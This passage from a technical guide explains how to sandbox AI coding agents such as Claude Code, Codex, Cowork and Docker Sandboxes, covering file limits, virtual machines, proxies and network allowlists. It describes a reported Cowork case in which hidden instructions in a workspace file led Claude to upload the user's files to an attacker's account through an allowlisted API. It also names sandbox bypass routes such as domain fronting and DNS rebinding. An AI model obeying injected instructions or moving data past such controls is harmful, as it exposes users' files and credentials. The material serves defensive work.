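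The harness's own settings are even more sensitive. Anthropic warns that a command able to edit them could give itself new permissions or add a program that Claude Code starts outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore protects its settings files in the project and in the folders above it, and most of its own folder in the user's home. Users can't exempt individual paths from this protection and can only lift it by turning off all the file limits. Codex lets users override the protection of its `.codex` folder, but only with an explicit rule.

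Other products protect similar files. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, which documents the data company's coding agent, lists shell start-up files, git hooks and parts of the SSH configuration as write-protected regardless of the user's settings.

No such list can cover every file that somebody might later run, because the agent's job includes changing build scripts and tests, which are programs too. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. If Ana runs the repaired test in her own terminal, she runs the agent's code outside the sandbox. She should read the changes first or run the test inside the sandbox.

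A project written by somebody else can also come with its own settings. Claude Code doesn't let these turn off the file limits altogether, but it does accept some that loosen the sandbox, including a list of commands to run outside it, unless the user or an administrator has blocked this. Ana can block it by turning on strict sandbox mode with the `--settings` option when she starts Claude Code.

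### Why links must be resolved first

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. When a program opens the link, the kernel normally opens the file at that path instead. For example, Ana might make `shop/settings.ini` a link to a file in `/home/ana/shared` so that several projects can share it.

If `shop/settings.ini` is a link to a shared file outside `shop`, a check based only on the name would permit a write that changes the shared file. The check has to follow the link and apply the rules to the real location. With bubblewrap, the kernel does this automatically. It follows the link to a file on the read-only mount and refuses the write. Because the kernel checks the file as part of opening it, the link can't change between the check and the write. A harness that checks a path first and opens the file later has to guard against that change itself.

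Seatbelt also checks the resolved path, which can surprise people who write rules by hand. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so Anthropic tells users of the sandbox runtime to name `/private/tmp` when they allow writes to temporary files.

Claude Code protects the `.claude` folder in a developer's home folder, but some developers make it a symbolic link to a separate repository where they keep their settings. If Claude Code blocked writes only to the path `.claude`, a command could change the same files through the repository. On macOS, Claude Code therefore also blocks writes to the folder the link points to.

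### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The model has other ways to reach Ana's files, and some programs that Claude Code starts are outside the sandbox too:

- **File tools.** The model can read and edit files with tools that are part of the harness. These follow Claude Code's permission rules.
- **Hooks.** Claude Code has hooks of its own, which are commands that a user sets to run at certain points in a session. They run with the user's full access.
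- **Tool servers.** These programs give the model extra tools, such as access to a database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Servers on the laptop also have full access.
- **Exceptions.** Commands that Ana has excluded from the sandbox run outside it, as do approved retries and most commands that she types into Claude Code herself.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't restrict the harness's own file tools. If Ana blocks her cloud credentials with the sandbox rule `denyRead`, the test runner can't open them, but the harness's Read tool still can. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

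Permission rules limit the file tools. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, in Manual mode the tools can read inside the working folder without asking, while most edits need approval. Ana can write a permission rule that denies reading of a particular file. Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox policy, so one rule blocks both the Read tool and the test runner. A `denyRead` rule in the sandbox policy doesn't block the Read tool, so a permission rule is the better choice for a file that the agent should never see. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting applies to both the file tools and commands, and a newer setting stops the file tools from writing outside the working folders.

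Codex's sandbox restricts both its built-in file operations and the commands it starts. Tool servers, tools that control a browser or the desktop, and connections to other apps have separate controls, and the user can allow a command to run outside the sandbox. Bolin describes a `codex sandbox` command that can run other programs, such as a tool server, under the same restrictions.

Ana can close most of these gaps in Claude Code by running the harness itself inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which puts the same kind of operating-system limits on the file tools, hooks and local tool servers as on shell commands. But the harness needs more access than a test runner because it has to contact the model and save its own files. Ana must therefore make part of its settings folder writable, then protect the settings that could start a program outside the sandbox next time. If she forgets to write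 a settings file, the runtime still starts, with the network blocked and only a few folders writable, so a successful start doesn't prove that it has loaded her rules.

Anthropic recommends the runtime, a container, or a virtual machine for any session with approval prompts turned off, because the sandbox around shell commands is not enough on its own.

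## Containers and virtual machines

Jails, namespaces and the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex all rely on the laptop's kernel to enforce their limits. If a malicious package exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may get past every file rule Ana has written. She can reduce this risk by running the agent's commands under a different kernel, either in a virtual machine or in a container with a substitute kernel.

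### Which kernel handles a system call

If Ana's test opens `settings.ini`, the test runner makes a system call that a kernel has to carry out. The table shows which kernel does so in each kind of sandbox.

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the call | What hostile code would have to defeat to reach the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The laptop's kernel | The laptop's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor, then the laptop's kernel through the limited calls open to gVisor |
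| Small virtual machine (microVM), such as Firecracker | A minimal Linux kernel inside the virtual machine | The hypervisor, with its few simulated devices |
| Full virtual machine | A complete kernel inside the virtual machine | The hypervisor, with a larger set of simulated devices |

A container is a group of processes with its own file system and its own view of the machine. Docker starts each container from an image, a package containing programs such as Python and the libraries they need, so Ana wouldn't have to collect those files as she did for the chroot jail. The isolation comes mostly from namespaces. Docker also applies a seccomp filter, but the default one blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls. That count is an older one, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) found that it still held. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single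 flaw in the kernel, which containers share with the host, can be enough for an escape.

Macs have no Linux kernel, so tools such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the Mac's.

gVisor, which Google developed, takes over the kernel's role for a container. When the test runner asks to open a file, the call goes to gVisor, which does as much of the work as it can and asks the laptop's kernel for the rest. A seccomp filter limits gVisor itself to 84 kinds of system call in the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, so a test suite that opens thousands of small files would probably suffer more than one that mostly calculates.

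In a virtual machine, the test runner's call goes to a separate kernel, called the guest kernel. It handles most calls without involving the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine. When the guest kernel needs a disk or a network connection, it uses a simulated device, and a program on the host does the real reading or sending. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM as a stripped-down guest with a minimal Linux kernel, and names Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services. A full virtual machine, such as one made with VirtualBox or Parallels, can run a whole desktop system. It has the same kind of boundary but usually simulates more hardware, which requires more code that could contain a flaw.

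Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured some of these differences on one Linux server. They ran the same small Python job in five sandbox products and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host's kernel. They also checked whether code in each sandbox could read 28 details about the host, such as its processor model.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Three microVM products |
|---|---|---|---|
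| Kinds of system call reaching the host | 62 | 41 | 8 to 25 |
| Host details exposed, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

The container exposed the serial numbers of the host's disks, among other details. The container figures come from a single product, Daytona, which turns off Docker's usual seccomp filter, so they may not be typical. With fewer kinds of system call, hostile code can reach less of the host's kernel, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws remain in the part it can reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into an overall ranking.

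Like a chroot jail, a virtual machine doesn't stop the agent from reading files that Ana mounts inside it. Geiger (2026) makes a similar point about network access in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which run in virtual machines, contain kernel exploits but don't stop an agent from sending data out. NVIDIA's OpenShell catches such transfers but can't stop a kernel exploit. Geiger was writing for Red Hat, which sells the sandboxed containers, but the two protections do cover different failures.

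### gVisor containers for claude.ai

When Claude runs code in a claude.ai conversation, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. The container's files last for one session. If Ana pasted her failing test into a conversation, Claude could run it without being able to reach her other client's code. Claude also couldn't edit the project on her laptop, so she would have to copy the result back herself.

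This arrangement puts Anthropic's systems at risk instead of Ana's laptop. Anthropic had to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers' sessions apart. Most of the security work before launch went into network settings, how internal services identify one another, and the software that manages the containers. Capable attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years, so the company focused its reviews on the newer components it had built around them.

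### The virtual machine of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Most of its users are not programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command in an approval prompt, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on. It chose a full virtual machine, run by the operating system's own hypervisor (Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac, Microsoft's HCS on Windows). The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes.

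Anthropic designed Cowork on the assumption that Claude will misbehave at some point. Code in its virtual machine can access only the workspace folder the user selected and the user's `.claude` folder on the computer. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A misbehaving agent could damage the workspace, but it couldn't reach anything else unless the user connected it to other services.

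Cowork has three ways of mounting a folder. Suppose Ana uses it for her bookkeeping:

| Mode | What the agent can do | A folder it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open files | Last year's invoices, which the agent only has to add up |
| Read-write | Open, create, change and delete files | Drafts that Ana can easily replace |
| Read-write without deletion | Open, create and change files | This year's invoices, some of which need corrections |

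The third mode prevents one common accident, but an agent that can change a file can presumably also overwrite its contents, so Ana would still need a backup. Company administrators can restrict which folders employees mount.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full administrator powers inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest kernel, and Anthropic deliberately keeps them minimal because it relies mostly on the outer two.

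### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, runs each agent in its own microVM, with both the harness and the commands inside, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. A post on Docker's blog argues that ordinary containers suited programs whose contents the developer knew, and that a shared kernel was acceptable because the main worry was bugs in the developer's own software. An agent, however, may run code that nobody has reviewed.

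Programming agents often need Docker, for example to start a test database. Each microVM has its own Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers, so the agent doesn't need the Docker socket on Ana's laptop. The agent can also use administrator rights inside the microVM to install packages, because the product relies on the hypervisor to protect the laptop, not on user permissions inside the sandbox. When Ana deletes the sandbox, the virtual machine and everything stored in it are deleted too. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports on a version that runs on Docker's servers.

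Ana can choose how much of `shop` the agent gets:

| Mode | Access to `shop` on the laptop | Where the agent's changes go |
|---|---|---|
| Mountless | None | A folder inside the microVM |
| Direct mount | Read and write | Straight into `shop` |
| Clone | Read | A private copy inside the microVM, from which Ana can fetch them with git |

The usual command for starting a sandbox, `sbx run`, mounts the current folder directly, so the agent can edit git's hooks, which the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex keep read-only. Changes to hooks don't appear in git's normal list of differences, so Ana has to check them separately. Docker advises users to treat the agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger.

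Direct mounts also have a problem with hard links, which give one file two names. If a file in `shop` has a second name elsewhere on the laptop, a change made in the sandbox also appears under that name. Docker's access rules don't detect this, because they check only the name inside `shop`.

Clone mode solves both problems because the agent can't write to the original project. The agent can still read the whole project folder, including `.env` files that git ignores, so clone mode would suit Ana's repair well if she first moved any passwords out of `shop`. She would then review the agent's commit and merge it.

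### Running the whole agent or only its commands in the sandbox

Docker runs the whole agent in the sandbox, and Cowork originally did the same. One advantage is that the limits also apply to the harness's own file tools and hooks, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover. Another is that no part of the agent stays outside the sandbox, where it could make exceptions. Claude Code's harness can make exceptions, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or an approval from a tired user can lead it to run a command without the sandbox.

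In Cowork's original design, the agent loop, which exchanges messages with the model and requests actions, ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, and the user had no working product and no help fixing it. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out of the virtual machine, but the code that Claude writes still runs inside. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault when something goes wrong.

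According to Anthropic, moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network hosts code running inside it can reach. That is convincing for that code, but the limits no longer apply to the loop. The design is therefore only as safe as the loop's handling of the model's requests. For instance, if the loop offered the model a tool that worked directly on the computer, the virtual machine wouldn't restrict that tool.

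Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it and tended to break when it needed changes, and some of them relied on a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user might install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Docker Sandboxes has a similar exception, because local tool servers that the user registers through Docker's gateway run on the laptop. Ana could therefore run the whole agent in a microVM and still give it a tool that runs outside it.

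In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) recommends keeping the agent outside the sandbox from the start. In November 2026, he and the software company Prime Radiant released three prototypes that run an agent's commands in a separate Linux system on the same computer. The first simulates a whole PC in software, the second uses Apple's container system, and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand project with the QEMU virtual machine program. All three accept commands in the same format, so a user can use any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi.

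Ana would start one of these sandboxes in one terminal and the agent in another. The agent would run on her laptop as usual and send each command to the sandbox, which could access only the folders she had mounted and could not use the network unless she allowed it. A web page would show her a log of the sandbox's network requests.

Willison considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as the hosting company Fly does with its Sprites product. He decided against it because an agent that shares an environment with its commands can change itself or its surroundings in odd ways. For example, a command meant to delete temporary files could also delete part of the harness. The boundary is also easier to define and inspect when the agent is outside. He was also thinking of cheaper and smaller models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

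The weak point of an external sandbox is the connection between the agent and the sandbox. Most agents come with their own tools for running commands and editing files, and those tools run on the laptop. Willison's instructions for Pi therefore start it with its built-in tools turned off. If Ana forgot that option, Pi could presumably use those tools outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox was working properly.

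Running everything inside the container or virtual machine seems safer for an agent with many tools and extensions, because Ana doesn't have to find and redirect each tool. An external sandbox is easier to justify for a simple agent like Pi, or for a product like Cowork, whose developer controls the harness and can test that every command goes to the right place.

### Comparisons of sandbox tools

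Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, compares four tools for Kudelski Security, a cybersecurity company: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The comparison dates from 23 November 2026 and covers both shared-kernel tools and microVMs:

| Tool | What isolates the agent | Separate kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| nono | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock on Linux | No |
| OpenShell | Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls | No |
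| Docker Sandboxes | A microVM | Yes |
| Microsandbox | A microVM | Yes |

The entries for nono and the two microVM tools follow Prasakis's classification. The entry for OpenShell comes from NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), a marketing page that names OpenShell as the best tool. microsandbox runs on macOS, Linux and Windows.

The kernel is only one basis for comparison. *GenAI development platform part 3* (2026) introduces Isolarium, which can run an agent under nono or in a container, and rates nono as less secure even though both share the host's kernel. The rating is lower because an agent under nono can reach some of the host's files, so it depends partly on settings. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but thinks the comparison between microVMs and Seatbelt depends on the kind of attack, and leaves that comparison to future research.

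TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) describes a test of four sandboxes: Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two of TNG's own tools, one of them based on a container. TNG built a fake app with a `.env` file full of API keys, which are credentials for online services, and tried six types of attack against the sandboxes. None of the four blocked every attack, but each did better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the result because two of the tools were its own. The test didn't include Docker Sandboxes or Microsandbox, so it can't determine how much a separate kernel would have helped.

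Prasakis compared microVM tools on convenience instead. He ran 23 tests of whether a tool had built-in support for tasks such as sharing files with the laptop. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, which he developed, scored highest. He chose the tests after an informal survey in which fewer than 40% of 68 coding agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited the respondents mainly through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, so the figure is only a rough indication.

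### What isolation hides from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack, and can alert the security team or stop a program. Suppose Ana borrows a laptop from a client that uses EDR, and a package in her test starts a program that the package has no reason to run. Under bubblewrap, that program is an ordinary process on the laptop, so the EDR can monitor it.

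If the same thing happens in Cowork's virtual machine, the program appears only in the guest kernel's process list. The EDR detects a single hypervisor process and can't inspect what runs inside it. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork asked about this problem, which Anthropic had overlooked. It results from the same isolation that contains Claude. Docker Sandboxes should have it too, since processes in its microVMs are also invisible from the laptop.

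Some of the agent's activity is still visible outside the microVM. With a direct mount, the agent's changes to `shop` appear on the laptop immediately, and Docker sends the agent's permitted web traffic through a proxy on the laptop. EDR software could probably observe both, but it couldn't identify which program inside the microVM was responsible.

Administrators can export a record of events from Anthropic's Cowork in OTLP, a standard format for logs and other monitoring data. A security team could use it to reconstruct what the agent did on Ana's borrowed laptop. But administrators retrieve these logs after the fact, which Anthropic acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. If the unexpected program had deleted files in the workspace, the team could use the logs to find out how it happened, but not to prevent it. If a company requires live monitoring of every work computer, that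 may be a reason not to allow Cowork.

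## Outbound firewalls and filtering proxies

An outbound firewall controls where an agent can send data, which file limits and a separate kernel don't do. The safest version uses a default-deny rule, which blocks all egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) except to the few destinations the task needs.

A default-deny rule is safer than a list of forbidden destinations because nobody can name every bad host in advance. In November 2026, InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reported that agents running the Qwen3.8 model had tried to contact Alibaba Cloud addresses that the model had invented. Nobody outside Alibaba knew why. No list of forbidden hosts would have included those addresses, but a default-deny rule blocks them even when nobody can explain the attempts.

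### Packet filters and proxies

Suppose Ana's test needs a package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at the hostname `pypi.org`. Computers send data to numerical IP addresses, so pip, Python's package installer, first looks up the hostname's address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It then connects to that address, normally on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic.

A packet filter is a firewall that checks the addresses, port and protocol of each packet, the small unit in which computers send data. It does not check the hostname that pip looked up, so to permit only PyPI, Ana would have to list PyPI's current addresses. These can change, and large sites often share addresses with unrelated sites served by the same content delivery company. If she permitted port 443 everywhere instead, the agent could reach almost the whole web. The FreeBSD setup on wal.sh had this weakness.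 Wiesen's team rejected port and address rules for Codex on Windows because they wanted to cut off one group of processes, not port 443.

Packet filters work better for broad rules. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic*, a blog series, uses one to let Claude Code reach the internet but not other machines on the local network. For regular use, *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* recommends allowing only specific destinations.

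When pip uses a proxy, it sends the proxy a request to connect to `pypi.org` on port 443, so the proxy can check the hostname against an allowlist. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens a tunnel, and pip and PyPI exchange encrypted data through it. The proxy can't read that data, as Anthropic explains in its guide to secure deployment, unless somebody has set it up to decrypt the traffic.

| | Packet filter | Proxy that reads hostnames | Proxy that decrypts traffic |
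|---|---|---|---|
| Information it has | Addresses, port, protocol | Requested hostname and port | The whole request, including the page, the action and any credential |
| Can it tell PyPI from an unrelated site? | Only if their addresses differ | Yes | Yes |
| Can it tell one GitHub repository from another? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it tell a download from an upload? | Not reliably | Not reliably | Usually |

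A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the program gives it. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that hostile code could exploit this through domain fronting, in which the stated hostname hides the request's real destination.

### Name lookups

A filter that checks web traffic but ignores DNS lookups leaves a narrow route out, because the server that answers a lookup may belong to the domain's owner, who then learns which name the program requested. httpjail, an experimental tool for filtering an agent's web requests, permitted all DNS traffic by default (Willison, 2025, *5 posts tagged “codex-cli”*).

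One remedy is a DNS server that answers only for permitted names. But a program that already has an IP address doesn't need a lookup, so this works only if something else blocks the direct connection. Claude Code's proxy checks each name against the allowlist and looks up only the permitted ones itself, so Ana's test runner needs no access to DNS.

The owner of a permitted domain decides which address it points to, and could choose one that belongs to the user's own machine. Claude Code's proxy refuses the connection if a name resolves only to local addresses. These include 127.0.0.1, where services on Ana's laptop listen, and 169.254.169.254, where machines at many cloud providers fetch information about themselves. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

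Codex's proxy has a similar check, which also covers private company networks and refuses any name whose lookup fails. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that the check doesn't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which a domain's owner changes the address between the check and the connection. To prevent it fully, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises anyone worried about hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer. A packet filter that blocks local addresses would be one such control.

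### How an agent's commands are made to use the proxy

Programs can ignore a proxy if they have another way out, as they did in Codex's first Windows prototype. A reliable design removes the other way out first. When Claude Code's sandbox is on and Ana's agent runs pip, the request goes through four stages:

1. **No direct route.** On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
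2. **A local channel.** Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell pip to send its request to a local port. On Linux, a small relay program passes the request out of the namespace through a Unix socket.
3. **A proxy outside the sandbox.** The proxy runs on Ana's laptop with normal network access, and commands in the sandbox can't change its rules.
4. **A check against the allowlist.** The proxy compares `pypi.org` with the permitted and forbidden names, looks up its address, and either connects or refuses.

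The proxy variables only affect tools that honor them. If pip ignored them, it would try to connect directly and fail, because the first stage had removed the route.

The same arrangement works with stronger isolation. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container with no network, connected to a proxy on the host by a single Unix socket. A microVM can also have no external network interface and reach the proxy through a channel the hypervisor provides. In the cloud, an administrator can put the agent on a private network and add a packet filter that permits connections only to the proxy. The filter then needs only one rule, and the proxy handles the hostnames. Docker also blocks any connection from its sandboxes that doesn't go through its proxy on the host.

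Some legitimate tools stop working under these designs. Most database drivers and the ordinary `ssh` command ignore the proxy variables, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to a permitted host. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, which also removes the file limits. For programs in a container, an administrator can instead use a transparent proxy, which intercepts connections whether or not the program uses the proxy variables. This also helps with JavaScript programs run in Node.js, whose built-in `fetch()` function ignores those variables by default.

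### Network access in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox starts with the proxy running and an empty allowlist, while Codex starts with the network off for commands. Both block all connections at first, but they differ once the user starts to grant access.

If Ana turns on network access in Codex's usual sandbox settings, commands get unrestricted internet access. To limit it, she also has to turn on a separate feature called `network_proxy` and list the permitted domains. OpenAI's documentation, as of May 2026, set out the combinations:

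| Network access | `network_proxy` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No connection |
| On | Off | Any host |
| On | On | Only hosts that the rules permit |

The configuration in the middle row seems the easiest mistake to make, since a developer who needs one package may turn on the first switch and stop there. A similar mistake is possible with Codex's newer permission profiles. OpenAI says a profile with network access gives commands the full network by default, and that most profiles should therefore include domain rules.

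In Claude Code, users add the hosts they want to an allowlist, and the permission mode determines what happens when a command needs another host. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt the first time a command needs a new host. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a second model reviews that list together with the command. An approved host is open only to that command while it runs. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the prompts, commands can reach hosts outside the allowlist. The `strictAllowlist` setting prevents this by refusing those hosts in every mode. Users should turn it on before leaving an agent unattended.

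| | Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Codex, with its proxy on |
|---|---|---|
| List at the start | Empty | Empty |
| If a rule permits a host and another forbids it | The host stays blocked | The host stays blocked |
| Private company network | Reachable if the hostname is on the list | Blocked unless the user makes an exception |
| UDP, a protocol for calls, games and some web traffic | Blocked | Available through the proxy by default |
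| The product's own web tools | Separate permission rules | Separate setting; searches use OpenAI's stored copy of the web by default |

The proxy doesn't limit the two products' web tools. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which reads web pages, runs outside the sandbox and can visit hosts that aren't on the commands' allowlist. If Ana writes a rule that lets WebFetch read a documentation site, Claude Code also adds that site to the commands' allowlist, so commands can then send data there. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" at a network prompt saves the same kind of rule.

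OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own engineers that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published example permits OpenAI's own subdomains and a Microsoft login page, and forbids Pastebin, a site where people post text. Forbidding Pastebin by name makes sense because an engineer, or the model that reviews requests, might otherwise approve it, whereas a strict allowlist would block it by default.

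### Set-up and work in Codex cloud

Codex cloud runs tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers, and separates fetching packages from working on the code. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a task begins with a set-up script that installs the project's packages. The script has internet access and can use any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. All traffic in both phases goes through OpenAI's proxy.

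This would suit Ana's repair. The packages would already be in the container when the agent started, so she could leave the network off while it read the project and ran the test. A cached copy of the container keeps the installed packages for up to 12 hours, so later tasks start faster. If the agent needed another package, it couldn't download it, and Ana would have to change the set-up script or grant network access.

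During set-up, installing a package can run its author's code with full internet access and the user's secrets available. The separation protects against an agent that follows hostile instructions, but not against a malicious package during installation.

For tasks that need the internet while the agent works, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a choice between an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies", and the whole internet. The preset's 71 domains include package registries for many languages, but also `google.com`, `azure.com` and several code hosts, which offer far more than packages. Ana could start from the empty list and add two or three domains.

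She could also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web's methods for fetching pages and asking about them. This blocks POST and PUT, the usual methods for uploads. A proxy can check the method only if it can read the request, so OpenAI's proxy presumably decrypts encrypted traffic when this restriction is on. The restriction makes large uploads much harder, but a program could still send out some data in the addresses it requests.

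An agent's outbound traffic can also go to private networks. In October 2026, Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, reported that Codex cloud can now connect to a user's own tools through its product. Anyone who sets this up needs rules for those private connections too.

### An allowlist for Ana's test

Suppose Ana is back on her laptop, where most of the packages in `shop` come from PyPI and one comes directly from a public GitHub repository. She needs three allowlist entries, one for GitHub and two for PyPI, which serves its package files from a second hostname. She adds the port to each because a Claude Code entry without a port permits every port on that host.

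| Entry | What the test needs | What else the entry makes available |
|---|---|---|
| `pypi.org:443` | Finding the right version of each package | Descriptions written by any package's author, and the account pages where authors manage their projects |
| `files.pythonhosted.org:443` | Downloading package files | Every other package on PyPI, including any malicious ones |
| `github.com:443` | Fetching one repository | Other public repositories and their issues; for anyone with an account, uploading code, creating repositories and posting comments |

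The first two entries mostly expose the agent to text and code written by strangers. The third also gives it a place to send data. Docker and Anthropic both warn that permitting `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration. Uploading to GitHub requires a credential, but it doesn't have to be Ana's, because any account holder can upload there.

The same allowlist entry can permit more functions in one product than in another. In Codex, `pypi.org` matches only that hostname, while `**.pypi.org` also matches every subdomain, including `upload.pypi.org`, where developers upload new packages. According to GitHub, the firewall of its Copilot cloud agent treats a plain domain as including its subdomains, so `pypi.org` would also cover the upload site there.

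Copilot's firewall also accepts full web addresses, so an administrator can permit one folder on a server and everything below it while blocking the rest of the site. Ana could use such a rule to permit only the repository she needs instead of all of GitHub. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not tool servers or set-up steps, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

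Ana could avoid the GitHub entry by downloading that package before the agent starts, as Codex cloud's set-up script would. She would then need only the two PyPI entries. Installing everything beforehand would make those unnecessary too, and is probably her best choice because the repair has no obvious need for other packages.

A longer list of allowed hosts may be unavoidable when the whole harness runs in the sandbox, because the harness must contact the model. deer's *Network & Auth Proxy*, which documents a tool for running Claude Code in a sandbox, gives a default list of seven hosts, including the npm package registry, two GitHub hosts and `api.anthropic.com`, through which Claude Code reaches the model.

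### The Files API case in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork's allowlist also included `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to work. The same hostname serves Anthropic's Files API, which lets customers upload files to their own accounts. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a user's files could leak through this API.

In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

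Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that intercepts and inspects requests to its API. Each Cowork virtual machine has its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token. The proxy therefore rejects uploads that use someone else's credential, even though the hostname is on the allowlist. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

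Unlike Claude Code's proxy, the new one runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one from any other customer's program, while the virtual machine can identify the session's token. However, an agent that gained administrator privileges in the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, so the fix depends partly on preventing that.

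Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it. In Cowork, permission to contact the model also included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account.

This is a better way to judge a list than counting its entries, because Ana's two PyPI entries are less dangerous together than `github.com` alone. A list can also become riskier without anyone editing it, because the owner of a permitted site may later add an upload or messaging function. OpenAI similarly notes that Codex's domain rules limit where traffic can go but don't determine whether a permitted destination is trustworthy.

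### Decrypting proxies

Cowork's repair worked because the new proxy could read the credential in each request. A proxy can read most other encrypted traffic only if the sandbox is configured to allow it. When pip connects to PyPI, it checks the site's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity and is signed by an authority pip trusts. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate instead, and pip accepts it only if an administrator has added the proxy's signing authority to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.

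There are then two encrypted connections, one from pip to the proxy and another from the proxy to PyPI. Between them, the proxy has the request in readable form and can apply much finer rules:

- It can permit one repository on a code host and refuse the others.
- It can permit downloads and refuse uploads.
- It can require a particular account's credential, as in Cowork, or add one that the agent never receives.
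- It can compare the hostname inside the request with the one the program stated, which helps against domain fronting.
- It can record what the agent sent, so an investigator has more than a list of hostnames.

Decryption alone provides none of these protections. Claude Code's experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting makes its proxy decrypt traffic so that it can insert credentials, but Anthropic says the setting adds no content filtering. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes hooks in Codex's proxy for handling decrypted traffic. In either case, someone has to write rules for each service, which requires knowing how the service marks an upload, a repository or an account. The rules may need to change whenever the service does.

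Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject a decrypting proxy's certificate until somebody configures them separately. On Macs, command-line tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may fail their certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic offers a setting for people who use a decrypting proxy with such tools, `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, but it weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

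The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers, because it can read passwords, private code and other data that encryption would normally hide from every program between the agent and the site. Anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate websites to programs that trust its certificate. The administrator should therefore install the certificate only in the sandbox, not on the whole laptop, and decide how long to keep any records of the traffic.

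A user who connects a custom proxy to Claude Code becomes responsible for filtering the traffic sent to it, because Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address checks no longer apply to that traffic. The sandbox has two proxy channels, one for web requests and one for other connections, and a command can use either. If the user replaces only one, Claude Code's domain lists still apply to the other, but a command can avoid them by using the replacement.

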